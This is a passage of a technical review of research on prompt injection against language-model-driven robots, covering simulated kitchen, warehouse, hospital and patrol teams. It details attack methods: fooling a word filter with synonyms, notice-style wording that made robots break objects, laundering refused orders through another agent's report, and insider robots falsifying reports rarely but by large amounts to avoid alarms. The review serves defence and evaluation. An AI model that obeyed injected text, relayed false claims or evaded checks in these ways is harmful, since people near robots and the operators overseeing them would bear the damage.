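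| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly, and none of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but sorting fruit doesn't require reading. Covering text would hide bay numbers from the pallet truck along with the malicious notes, and would hide medicine labels from a hospital robot.

Dorzhiev's filter has a similar problem. It first checks messages for suspicious words and patterns, then lets a second language model decide on doubtful ones. It stopped all the known attacks, but 58 of 570 disguised attempts (10.2%) got through. All 58 came from two of the 19 disguised texts, one with a synonym missing from the word list and one with altered spelling. The first stage passed both texts as clean, so the second model never examined them.

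Much of the filter's success came from a rule that blocked any message naming both zones, which would also block normal warehouse orders such as "take the pallet from zone A to zone B." Dorzhiev reports no false alarms in 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone and so could not have triggered the rule. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 20 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 14%. The filter also did not inspect the lidar summaries.

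Burbano and colleagues doubt that authenticating text can solve the problem on a public street, where a robot can't know who might have a legitimate reason to hold up a sign. Authentication is easier in a warehouse because the operator decides which labels belong there. A separate program could read the bay labels, compare them with a fixed list and give only the bay number to the planning model, so that a sentence on a parcel would never reach the model. Somebody could still move a genuine label to the wrong bay. The CHAI team plans to study ways to authenticate text that a robot sees, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

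### How well current models resist injection

Most of the robot experiments used models well behind the current best, and tests of software agents suggest that newer models are much more resistant to prompt injection. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, one strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6% (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). By July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. However, OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

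The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A robot that reads signs through a camera arguably resembles the second setting more than the first.

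Developers also publish different tests, which makes their models hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's browser tests for Opus 4.8 with OpenAI's internal test of connectors, which link GPT-5.5 to outside services.

None of these figures comes from a robot. Anthropic lists coding, computer use, influence operations and prompt injection among the agent safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, but its summary doesn't mention robots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions progress on robotics evaluations, but as evidence of the models' capabilities rather than their resistance to attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also lists prompt injection in agentic systems among the system card's topics. Testing how these models respond to notes on a worktable would be easy, since Samarakoon and colleagues needed only photographs.

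Even a good result wouldn't apply to every robot. According to UC Santa Cruz, InternVL can run on a robot's own hardware, while GPT-4o needs a cloud connection. Manufacturers that want their robots to work offline may still choose small models for years after the best cloud models have become hard to fool.

### Two hundred looks at the same sign

Suppose a misleading sign has a 1% chance of working each time a robot sees it, and 20 robots each pass it ten times. If *p* is the chance of success per exposure, *n* is the number of exposures and each exposure is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

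1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The formula multiplies the chances that the sign fails at each exposure, then subtracts the result from 1. Even if *p* were 0.1%, the sign would have an 18% chance of working at least once. An attack success rate that looks excellent for a single conversation may therefore be too high for a fleet.

Real exposures are not independent, however. Robots in a fleet often run the same model with the same instructions, and here they see the same sign in the same place. If the sign fails on the first robot, it will probably fail on the second for the same reason. In the worktable trials, GPT-4o followed the notes 30% of the time when the order named both the fruit and the basket. If the showings were independent, a note picked at random would have had a 97% chance of working at least once in ten showings. But half of the notes never worked with that order, so the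 actual chance in those trials was at most 50%.

Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate for one attempt would imply 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

An attacker can also raise the risk above the formula's estimate by watching the robots pass and changing the sign after each failure, which is easy if the sign is a screen. Later exposures may then be more likely to succeed.

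Dependence also affects how many robots fail together. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 200, the expected number of successes is two, whether or not the exposures are independent. If they are independent, one or two robots will probably obey the sign, at different times. If all 200 exposures have the same outcome, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that every robot obeys the sign every time it passes. An operator who sees one robot turn the wrong way at a sign should stop the others before they reach it.

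## One language model planning for several robots: the kitchen simulation

When each robot plans for itself, a misleading sign can affect only the robots that see it. When one language model plans for the whole fleet, a robot may act on text that only its teammate saw. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja and colleagues measured this across 252 runs of a planner that directed one to three simulated robots.

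### The planner and the kitchen

They attacked LLaMAR, a system that Morrison Orozco, Navak and colleagues (2024) designed to direct several household robots at once. LLaMAR calls a language model separately for each of several jobs. The Planner breaks the operator's order into subtasks, such as taking the tomato to the fridge. The Actor chooses the next action for every robot. After the robots move, the Verifier checks which subtasks they have finished, and the cycle starts again.

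The 2024 design also has a Corrector, which works out why an action failed and suggests another, but the published code that Nagaraja and colleagues used leaves it out. In the original tests, LLaMAR completed 66% of tasks with all four modules and 45% without the Corrector. The attacked version was therefore probably less capable than the original.

The robots always worked in the same kitchen in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. In most runs, they had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The model was GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 vision models that LLaMAR originally used. A separate program scored each run from the simulator's record of every object, so injected text could not distort the scores.

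This planner often failed even without an attack. One robot put all the groceries away in 7 of 10 runs, and two robots did so in 2 of 5. But no robot did anything harmful in the team runs without an attack, so the injected text is the obvious cause of the damage in the attacked runs.

The usual harmful goal was to break a mug and an egg. In tests on a single robot, the robot carried out 20% of the harmful actions when its observations included a bare instruction, and 70% when they included the same request worded as a notice about the surroundings. Across three styles of wording, requests placed in the observations had an average success rate of 63% for the two breakages and 15% for a goal that required four actions in the right order.

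On another task, the mug was one of the things to put away. The robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, each time before moving it to the fridge. In those runs, the robot could not finish the task even if it went back to work.

### One prompt for every robot

The team tests used robots called Alice, Bob and Charlie. At each step, LLaMAR's Actor makes one call for all of them, with a prompt that lists what Alice sees, then what Bob sees, and so on. For two robots, this amounts to:

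(*a*₁, *a*₂) = Actor(order, *o*₁, *o*₂, shared notes)

Here *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the two robots' observations, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their next actions, and the shared notes include a joint memory and the list of subtasks. Each action can depend on both observations, which helps the robots cooperate. For example, if Alice sees a tomato beside Bob, the model can send Bob to fetch it. But a false notice in Alice's observations can also affect Bob's action. The attacker does not have to send Bob a message or tamper with his software, and Bob's camera may show nothing unusual.

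Nagaraja and colleagues used the notice-like wording for these tests and usually added it to only one robot's observations.

| Team | Robot whose observations contained the text | Runs in which teammates acted harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots | Alice, listed first | Bob: 5 of 5 |
| Two robots | Bob, listed second | Alice: 0 of 5 |
| Three robots | Alice, listed first | Bob: 3 of 5; Charlie: 3 of 5 |
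| Three robots | Charlie, listed last | Alice: 0 of 5; Bob: 0 of 5 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both groups had the same underlying rate. For 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, the two-sided probability is about 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few runs. For 3 of 5 against 0 of 5, it is about 0.17, so the three-robot result is much weaker evidence on its own.

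### The clean robot did the damage

When the text was in Alice's observations, Bob made an average of 2.0 harmful attempts per run, while Alice made 0.6 and took 23.6 actions towards putting the groceries away. The planner had in effect assigned the breakages to Bob and kept Alice on the original job. Whoever placed the text in front of Alice had no authority over Bob but got the planner to use its own, which made the planner a confused deputy.

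An operator reading the action log would probably suspect Bob. Repairing Bob's camera or reinstalling Bob's software would not help, because the false text came in through Alice.

When the text was in Bob's observations, Bob did all the damage, averaging 6.6 harmful attempts. The team completed 80% of the harmful actions in both cases, so the choice of robot affected who did the damage more than the amount of damage.

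In 13 of the 30 team runs with injected text, the robots put the groceries away and also did at least some of the damage. A warehouse supervisor who checked only whether the pallet had reached bay 4 would miss an attack like this.

Nagaraja and colleagues also suggest that clean robots detect a struggling teammate and work harder to compensate. Their most striking example is the three-robot team with the attack text in Charlie's observations, which finished the groceries in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 5 without an attack. Chance could easily produce that difference (*p* ≈ 0.52). Alice took more grocery-related actions when Bob was distracted, but a central planner would cause this just by assigning her the remaining subtasks.

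### Is prompt order the cause?

The researchers conclude that harmful instructions spread only to robots listed later in the prompt. They argue that the model chooses Alice's action before it reaches an instruction in Bob's part. This does not fit the Actor prompt that Morrison Orozco and colleagues published, which gives both robots' observations before the model writes anything. The model is then supposed to explain its reasoning before naming either action, so it already has Bob's observations when it chooses Alice's action.

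The way language models process a prompt offers a more plausible mechanism. When processing each word, most models can use earlier words but not later ones, so the model processes Bob's observations in light of Alice's, but not the reverse. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this restriction favours early text in networks with many layers. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) find that other parts of the architecture have different effects, and that the beginning and end often have the most influence. Either theory could explain why text in Alice's part has an advantage, but not why text at the end would have no effect on her at all.

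An experiment outside robotics shows that GPT-4o-mini can apply later text to earlier answers. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, put five users' questions into one call and added an instruction to a randomly chosen question, telling the model to alter every answer. The attack succeeded on 93.2% of answers. If influence could only run forward, an instruction in the first question could reach all five answers, one in the second could reach four, and so on. The average could then be at most:

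(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 25 = 60%

The measured rate is far above that limit. The first position was the most effective for the models compared, and the last tended to work better than the middle.

Other studies found that injected text worked better at the end. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) moved injected text from the first line of a code submission to the last, and its success rate rose from 53% to 87%. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Flash also worked best at the bottom of a document. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that the size and direction of the effect could depend on the model family and the type of attack. These studies measured a single judgement or ranking of documents, so they are only a partial guide to a planner that writes actions for several robots.

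The kitchen results may instead reflect how the planner divides up work. Yue and Yao's instruction applied to every answer, whereas breaking a mug is a single job that either robot can do. The planner may have given that job to whichever robot was less busy. In three-robot runs without an attack, Alice did the most grocery work and Charlie the least. Even when both robots in a pair had the text in their observations, Bob made 7.2 harmful attempts per run and Alice made 2.4. If so, the job stayed with Bob when he received the text because he was less busy, not because the model could not pass it to Alice.

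Swapping the robots' order in the prompt, while keeping their names and starting positions the same, would help to separate these explanations, but Nagaraja and colleagues report no such test. They also never put the text in the middle robot's observations, although they predict that doing so would affect only Charlie. So far, the evidence shows a strong difference between Alice and Bob in one set-up, and prompt order is one possible cause.

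### Giving each robot its own call

The researchers then changed the Actor so that it made a separate call for each robot:

*a*ᵢ = Actor(order, *o*ᵢ, shared notes)

The prompt for Bob's action no longer contained Alice's observations. The Planner, the Verifier and the shared notes stayed the same. The table compares the two designs when only Alice's observations contained the text.

| Result | One shared call | Separate calls |
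|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Bob acted harmfully | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful actions completed by the team | 90% | 50% |
| Alice's harmful attempts per run | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Runs in which the team finished the groceries | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Bob stopped doing damage, but Alice did more than before. When both robots' observations contained the injected text, Bob acted harmfully in all five runs, even though he had his own model call. Separate calls therefore limited the spread of an injection but did not make the robots better at resisting one.

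The separation was also incomplete. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the Planner read Alice's observations and added a harmful subtask to the list that Bob received. Bob ignored the subtask and followed the operator's original order. His safety in those runs depended on how the model weighed the order against the list, and another model might weigh them differently.

The paper's account of harmful subtasks conflicts with its statement elsewhere that text in the observations reaches only the Actor. The account of harmful subtasks is more plausible, because the Planner prompt in the 2024 LLaMAR paper includes the robots' observations.

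Shared memory remained another route, and with wording tailored to it, Bob carried out a harmful action in one of five runs.

### What five runs can establish

Bob's harmful behaviour fell from 60% to 0%, but each condition had only five runs, and the difference between 3 of 5 and 0 of 5 has a two-sided *p* of about 0.17. The researchers had already run the same shared-call condition once, and Bob acted harmfully in all five of those runs. Combining the two sets gives 8 of 10 against 0 of 5, which lowers *p* to about 0.007.

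Pooling assumes that the chance of harmful behaviour was the same in both sets. This requires the prompts, the code and the version of GPT-4o-mini to have stayed effectively unchanged, but OpenAI hosts the model and could have changed it between sets. The earlier rate of 100% and the later rate of 60% are compatible with the assumption (*p* ≈ 0.44), but five runs in each set are too few to detect a moderate change. Choosing to pool after seeing the results also makes the smaller *p* weaker evidence than it appears. The later comparison doesn't require pooling, because the researchers ran both designs in the same phase, but it is too small to be conclusive.

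The three-robot tests add some support. With separate calls, neither Bob nor Charlie acted harmfully in any of five runs, whereas with a shared call each did so in three of five. Separate calls probably reduce spread, at least for this wording, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0 in 5 includes true rates as high as 52%. Ten runs of each design with the same percentages would have lowered *p* to about 0.01 without pooling.

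The evidence is weaker for the fall in team attack success from 0.90 to 0.50. Each run has two possible breakages, so these rates represent nine harmful actions out of ten and five out of ten. The difference has a *p* of about 0.14 even if the two breakages in a run are treated as independent, which they are not.

### From the simulation to working robots

The researchers tested only GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. The choice of model can matter a lot. When Yue and Yao told each model to treat the questions independently, attack success fell from 93.2% to 52.8% on GPT-4o-mini, but from 69.8% to 0.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding text that tried to cancel this instruction raised the rates to 84.9% and 1.7%. Newer models might also resist the notice in the kitchen. But any shared call gives the model every robot's observations, so the risk depends on how well the model ignores instructions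 in them.

The attack also did not require a robot to read a sign, because the researchers inserted the words directly. LLaMAR as published has no text recognition, so a real notice on the counter would not have entered the prompt as text. The researchers assumed the system had no safety filters or injection detection, either of which could stop some attacks before they reached the planner.

The simulator also carried out nearly every harmful action the model chose, whereas a real arm might fail to grasp the mug. It does not model fire or injury, and it lets a robot slice an egg that is already broken. The success rates therefore measure how readily this planner issued harmful commands, not how often real robots would cause accidents.

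### What the recommended designs cost

Nagaraja and colleagues draw four design principles from their results. The best supported is to keep each robot's observations separate. LLaMAR without the Corrector makes three model calls per step for any number of robots, but giving each robot its own Actor call brings the total to 2 + *n* for *n* robots, or seven for a team of five.

The greater drawback may be poorer coordination. If Bob's call no longer includes what Alice sees, he may go for the same tomato or block her way to the fridge. Robots already got in each other's way in the original LLaMAR tests. The published results include no unattacked runs with separate calls, so they don't measure how much ordinary work would suffer.

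Research on coordination gives mixed evidence about whether robots perform worse without a central planner. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) cites a benchmark on which fully decentralised planning succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a hybrid of central and local planners. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2023) also found that hybrids worked best. But a single planner has trouble with large teams, because its prompt grows with every robot. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues gave each robot its own model and report more successes in fewer steps than with the systems they used for comparison.

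Driving tests in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, by Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), fall between these results. One model planned faster than two when a pair of simulated vehicles had few places to visit, but the gap narrowed as the number of places rose from two to nine. The design may also suit fleets at risk of injection, because the planners do not need to exchange free text. Instead, a geometric checker sends each vehicle's planner the places and times at which it would come too close to the other vehicle. However, a collision checker would not flag a robot breaking a mug, and the paper does not test the design against attacks.

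A fleet could also use shared calls by default and switch to separate ones when it detects an attack. Yue and Yao suggest this for batches of questions. Their detector examines a model's internal activity and was right 92% to 93% of the time on unfamiliar attacks against two small models. It would be difficult to use with a hosted model such as GPT-4o-mini because customers cannot access the model's internal activity.

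The second principle is to separate shared memory as well. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which dividing a memory store between users, or filtering entries by owner, blocked leaks from one user to another. Robots have more reason to share memory than separate users do, because if Bob cannot read Alice's notes, he may have to search for lettuce she has already found. Nagaraja and colleagues did not test separate memories, and they regard selective filtering as unsolved.

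They also recommend protecting the operator's order from changes by other parts of the prompt and ending a run as soon as the task is complete. These measures should cause few problems in a kitchen, but in a warehouse a supervisor may need to redirect a truck halfway through a job, so the system would need a separate, authorised way to change the order.

Their last principle is to list robots that handle untrusted input at the end of the prompt. This takes almost no effort, but it has the weakest support. On a model that gives more weight to text at the end, it could make an attack more effective. Even in the kitchen simulation, Charlie was listed last and still carried out at least part of the harmful goal in all five runs where the injected text was in its observations.

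Because none of these measures stops a robot from following text in its own observations, the researchers also propose monitoring. One monitor would flag actions that the operator's order does not call for, such as breaking a mug while putting away groceries. Another would check whether the model's stated reasoning for a robot mentions threats that do not appear in that robot's own observations. The system would also have to record which input led to each action, so that Bob is not blamed for an instruction that came in through Alice. A later section covers this kind of provenance tracking.

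## Robots that coordinate by messages: the patrol, hospital and warehouse simulations

In the kitchen simulation of Nagaraja and colleagues, giving each robot its own model call usually stopped an injection from reaching the second robot. But robots that plan separately have to exchange messages about what they are doing, and a false claim can spread through those messages. Researchers first studied this kind of spread in software agents, language models that can use tools such as a web browser. Two studies from 2026 later tested it on simulated teams of robots.

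### Infection between software agents

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs. Each agent kept an album of recent images and chose one to show its partner. The researchers put a specially altered image into one agent's album. It made the agent behave harmfully and choose that image to share. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were behaving harmfully.

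The team described the spread with an equation from epidemiology. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. In each round half the agents ask questions, and a carrier that asks passes the image on with probability *β*. A carrier loses the image with probability *γ*, because newer pictures push it out of the album. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The first term is the rate of new infections and the second is the rate of recoveries. The outbreak dies out if *β* ≤ 2*γ*. This is the same threshold as *R* = 1 in the earlier discussion of Bluetooth worms, because a carrier infects about *β*/2 others per round and stays a carrier for about 1/*γ* rounds. Gu and colleagues knew of no practical defence that would meet the condition.

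*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a similar attack, using text that copied itself from one agent's output into the next agent's input. In a simulated town of 50 agents, the text reached every agent in about 11 turns, but only when it got the agents' memory system to rate it as important. Otherwise it soon disappeared. GPT-4o was more likely than GPT-3.5 to ignore the text, but when it did carry out the attack, it made fewer mistakes.

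A false claim can spread between agents without copying itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on systems that use agents' progress reports to decide what to do next. A malicious web page led a benign agent to report a problem that did not exist, and the system responded by running the attacker's code. This worked 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models, while ordinary prompt injections almost never got the same systems to run malicious code. In several cases the code ran even though an individual agent had refused on safety grounds. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the rest of the system as a trusted agent's report, and they class it as a confused deputy problem.

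Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that models which had refused a harmful command from a user or a document carried it out when another agent asked. Most of the models they tested had obeyed without a request from another agent, so the finding rests on the few that had refused. A possible reason, from *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), is that language models tend to rely too heavily on other agents' opinions, even when these contradict what the model already knows. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-copying attack under more realistic conditions, with 2,250 trials on unmodified agent software called OpenClaw, though still on a controlled test system.

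### Three ways to organise a team

How a claim spreads through a team of robots depends partly on who reads whose messages. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* compared several designs, three of which involve messages from the robots. Suppose three pallet trucks, each with its own language model, have to clear a loading area.

- In a decentralised system, or DMAS, the trucks talk among themselves. They take turns, and each reads what the others have written, until one of them announces a plan for all three.
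- In the first hybrid design, HMAS-1, a central planner drafts a plan and the trucks then discuss it among themselves.
- In the second hybrid design, HMAS-2, the central planner stays in charge. Each truck checks its own assignment and sends feedback, and the planner revises the plan until every truck agrees. The trucks do not message each other.

A false claim takes a different route in each design. In DMAS, a truck reads it in another truck's message. In HMAS-1, the truck reads it alongside a genuine central plan, so the claim can look like an update to that plan. In HMAS-2, only the planner reads the claim, and it acts as a confused deputy by sending a revised order to the other trucks, which are supposed to obey it.

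The 2023 comparison also found that robots in DMAS often repeated each other's messages without adding anything. This repetition slowed their decisions and could also help spread a false claim.

### A refused order and an accepted report

Suppose a truck's safety instructions forbid it to enter a bay where people are working. If a stranger orders it into bay 4 while people are there, the truck refuses. The stranger then tells the reception robot that bay 4 is clear, and the reception robot includes this in its next status message. The truck receives this as a routine report from another robot, with no instruction to break a rule. The rule allows the truck to enter a clear bay, so it can follow the rule correctly and still hit someone because the report is false.

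Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind in all three designs in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*. (The Huang of *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* is a different person.) Their study extends *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, a paper for the AI conference IJCAI 2026 that covered only DMAS.

The August study compares two attackers. The outsider's only access is speaking or typing to one entry robot. The outsider may know roughly how the team is organised, but cannot read its internal messages or the robots' positions. The attack program tries to get the entry robot to restate an unsupported claim as team information. It then sends follow-up prompts, up to a limit, until a robot does something forbidden.

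The insider controls one member of the team and sends false claims through that robot's normal message channel, so it doesn't need to persuade an entry robot. Neither attacker can change the language models, tamper with the network software or take over the central planner.

Message signatures would not stop either attacker, because the entry robot really did send the outsider's claim and the insider can use a robot with genuine credentials.

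### Five tasks and a score that can exceed 1

Huang and colleagues ran the tests in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, mostly with simulated Unitree Go2 robot dogs.

| Task | Team | Forbidden actions | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol | 6 robot dogs | Leaving an assigned zone | DMAS |
| Hospital | 3 robot dogs | Entering a private area or using a camera there | DMAS |
| Escort | 5 robot dogs | Breaking formation or mishandling hazardous cargo | DMAS |
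| Air and ground patrol | 6 robot dogs and 3 drones | Leaving an assigned zone | HMAS-1 and HMAS-2 |
| Item handoff | 8 robot dogs | False reports, unauthorised handovers or mismatched items | HMAS-1 and HMAS-2 |

The simulations used the models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Each combination of task, design, model and attacker had five runs with safety rules in the robots' prompts and five without them.

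To measure the damage, the researchers listed the forbidden actions that particular robots could take in each task, and called each one a slot. For *m* slots, the action-spread score is:

*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*

Each *s* is zero if the action did not happen. Otherwise it is the action's severity, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 if the claim reached the robot directly from the entry robot or the insider, and higher if it passed through other robots. For a camera violation in the hospital, the weight is 1 higher because the robot has to move into place before it can film.

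The insider's attack on the hospital shows how this works. The insider controls one of the three robots, which leaves two victims. Each victim has a movement slot of weight 1 and a camera slot of weight 2. If both robots do everything that is forbidden, the score is:

(1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 6/4 = 1.5

GPT-3.5 reached this score in every run, even with safety rules in its prompt. The score is not the share of forbidden actions carried out. If one victim carried out both forbidden actions and the other neither, the score would be 0.75, not 0.5. Huang and colleagues also report how many slots the robots filled, which is easier to compare between tasks.

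### How often the attacks worked

An outside attacker first has to get a claim past the entry robot. With safety rules in the prompts, the entry robot passed on the claim and at least one other robot adopted it in 92.9% of cases in DMAS, 45.5% in HMAS-1 and 30.4% in HMAS-2. After that, the attacker's follow-up prompts led to an unsafe action or further spread every time in DMAS and 54.9% of the time in HMAS-2.

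These rates do not isolate the effect of the design, because DMAS had different tasks from the other two. The next table pools the three models' runs that included safety rules and shows the share of possible forbidden actions that the robots carried out. The outsider's figures include actions by the entry robot, while the insider's exclude actions by the robot the attacker controlled.

| Task and design | Outsider | Insider |
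|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol, DMAS | 70% | 85% |
| Hospital, DMAS | 51% | 93% |
| Escort, DMAS | 64% | 71% |
| Air and ground patrol, HMAS-1 | 88% | 40% |
| Air and ground patrol, HMAS-2 | 14% | 25% |
| Item handoff, HMAS-1 | 23% | 37% |
| Item handoff, HMAS-2 | 18% | 27% |

The air and ground patrol is the best evidence that the design matters, because the team, task and models were the same in both versions. Routing everything through the planner cut the outsider's success from 88% to 14%. The same change made little difference in the item handoff. That task required the robots to inspect items and check whether the receiving robot could carry them, and even in HMAS-1 the outsider got a claim accepted only about 31% to 38% of the time. A task that requires evidence may therefore protect a team about as well as a central planner does.

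The insider usually did more damage than the outsider, but not on the HMAS-1 patrol. With GPT-4o, the outsider caused 31 of 45 possible violations there, and the insider caused none. This may be because the entry robot's own model rewrote the outsider's claim, possibly making it fit the team's conversation better than the insider's prepared messages. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

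Differences between models were just as large. On the warehouse patrol, the outsider's score out of 30 was 8 with GPT-4o, 27 with GPT-3.5 and 29 with Qwen3. (The Qwen3 robots filled 28 slots, so one violation apparently counted double.) But GPT-4o was not consistently safer. In the escort task, the outsider scored 22 out of 30 with GPT-4o and 10 with GPT-3.5. Each score comes from five runs, and robots in the same run influence each other, so the evidence is closer to five observations than to thirty.

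### How fast and how far the claims travelled

Huang and colleagues count one round for each prompt to the entry robot and one for each message delivered inside the team. With safety rules in place, the insider's attacks took an average of 21.7 rounds to reach their full extent, and the outsider's took 38.9.

Subtracting the internal messages from the total gives the number of prompts the outsider sent, which averaged from about 14 to 56 per run depending on the task, design and model. A visitor who gave a reception robot 56 prompts would be fairly conspicuous, and limiting the length of conversations with strangers would block many of these attacks. It would not block all of them, because the first violation in the HMAS-1 item handoff came in the first round with all three models.

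Monitoring only the entry robot would miss many unsafe events. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* recorded 832 unsafe events across its tests. The entry robot directly triggered 320, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 512 (61.5%). In 44.2% of the events, the claim had made at least three hops between robots, and in 10.3%, at least five.

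This is stronger evidence of continued spread than the two-robot test on Unitree's Bluetooth flaw, because these teams were large enough for a claim to spread beyond a second robot. But the attack program could retry when a robot didn't respond, so the result does not show that a single sentence would spread through a team on its own.

### Why safety prompts did not stop the spread

Huang and colleagues also gave individual robots unsafe requests and scored how well they resisted. Adding safety rules to the prompts raised the average score from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100 and had almost no effect on how well the robots did their ordinary work. The rules also reduced the damage from the team attacks. Averaged over the tasks and designs, the share of slots filled fell from 62% to 47% for the outsider and from 79% to 54% for the insider.

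The improvement in the individual scores was a poor guide to the improvement in the team. The warehouse patrol shows this most clearly.

| Model | Individual score without rules | Individual score with rules | Outsider's violations without rules | Outsider's violations with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 81.7 | 23 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Qwen3 | 55 | 98.3 | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

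Qwen3 became much better at refusing unsafe requests, but its robots committed as many violations as before. GPT-4o already had a perfect individual score, so the test could not show that the rules protected its team from most of the attack.

This is probably because the two tests measure different abilities. A robot can refuse an unsafe request if it recognises that the request breaks a rule. Resisting a false status report requires it to check a normal-looking message from another robot, and a rule against leaving a zone gives it no reason to do that. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried a gate that labels unverified claims before robots reuse them, which the section on provenance covers.

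### Which headline figures apply with safety prompts

The August study's abstract gives a success rate for each design but does not mention that two of these rates come from runs without safety rules.

The 96.7% for DMAS is the rate at which the entry robot got a claim accepted without the safety rules. With them, the rate was slightly lower, at 92.9%. The 88.3% for HMAS-2 is more misleading. It matches the item handoff with GPT-3.5 and no safety rules, where the robots carried out 53 of 60 forbidden actions. With the rules, they carried out 23 (38.3%). The 97.8% for HMAS-1 appears to come from runs with safety rules, because it matches the 44 of 45 violations recorded for each of GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 on the air and ground patrol.

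The HMAS-1 and HMAS-2 figures also come from particular models on a single task, while the DMAS figure is an average that measures an earlier stage of the attack. The three figures are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the designs.

The abstract of the IJCAI paper reports a "stealthiness score" of 0.81, which is the share of all messages that were sent between robots rather than by the attacker. The score does not measure whether a person or a monitoring program would notice the attack. The August study replaced it with separate counts of rounds and messages.

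### When robots can check each other's claims

A truck can check a suspect report about bay 4 by going to look, but this takes time. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studied this trade-off in a simulated team of four robots that mapped a grid of 36 cells. Each robot could take 14 measurements, which it could divide between mapping new cells and checking other robots' results. One of the four was an insider that reported false values.

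The insider in this study wants to damage the map without setting off more than a few extra alarms. Suppose it reports a value that is wrong by a large amount *V*, and a colleague checks that cell with probability *q*. If nobody checks, the map contains the full error. If somebody does, the two readings disagree, an alarm goes off and the team leaves the cell out of the map. The average damage is therefore about (1 − *q*)*V*, at a cost of about *q* alarms, which gives:

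damage per alarm ≈ *V*(1 − *q*)/*q*

More checking greatly reduces the damage. In tests without an attacker, robots running a simple fixed program checked 35% of the results that one selected robot was first to report, while robots controlled by the small language model Qwen3-8B checked 72%. At these rates, the formula gives damage per alarm of about 1.9*V* for the fixed program and 0.4*V* for the language model. In the attack tests, the same scripted insider, allowed two extra alarms, caused a total map error of 278 against the fixed-program team and 99 against the language-model team, on a map with values from 0 to 100. The insider exceeded its allowance against the language-model team, so it did less damage there at a higher risk of detection.

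Anand and Pappas show that an insider robot trying to stay undetected does best by falsifying its reports rarely but by large amounts, unless other robots check about 89% or more of its reports. Above that level, frequent small falsifications work better, and the appropriate defence is a detector that adds up small disagreements over time. None of the four-robot teams checked that large a share of reports.

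A language model playing the insider was much worse than a script at avoiding detection. Anand and Pappas gave it the alarm thresholds and the number of alarms it had already caused, but it still sent about 12 false messages per run and set off 10 to 12 extra alarms, whatever its allowance. A defender who counted alarms would have caught it during the run. The scripted insider did similar damage with far fewer alarms, so the model's weakness offers little protection against an attacker who can write a program.

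The amount of checking was also hard to predict. In teams of six, the language-model robots checked 84% of one robot's results when it had three neighbours and 72% when it had four, though an extra neighbour should have made checks more likely. A team can also run out of checks before the task ends, leaving the insider's later reports unchecked. Anand and Pappas propose setting a deadline for new measurements and saving some checks for after it. They prove that this guarantees a minimum level of checking under their assumptions, but they did not test the proposal.

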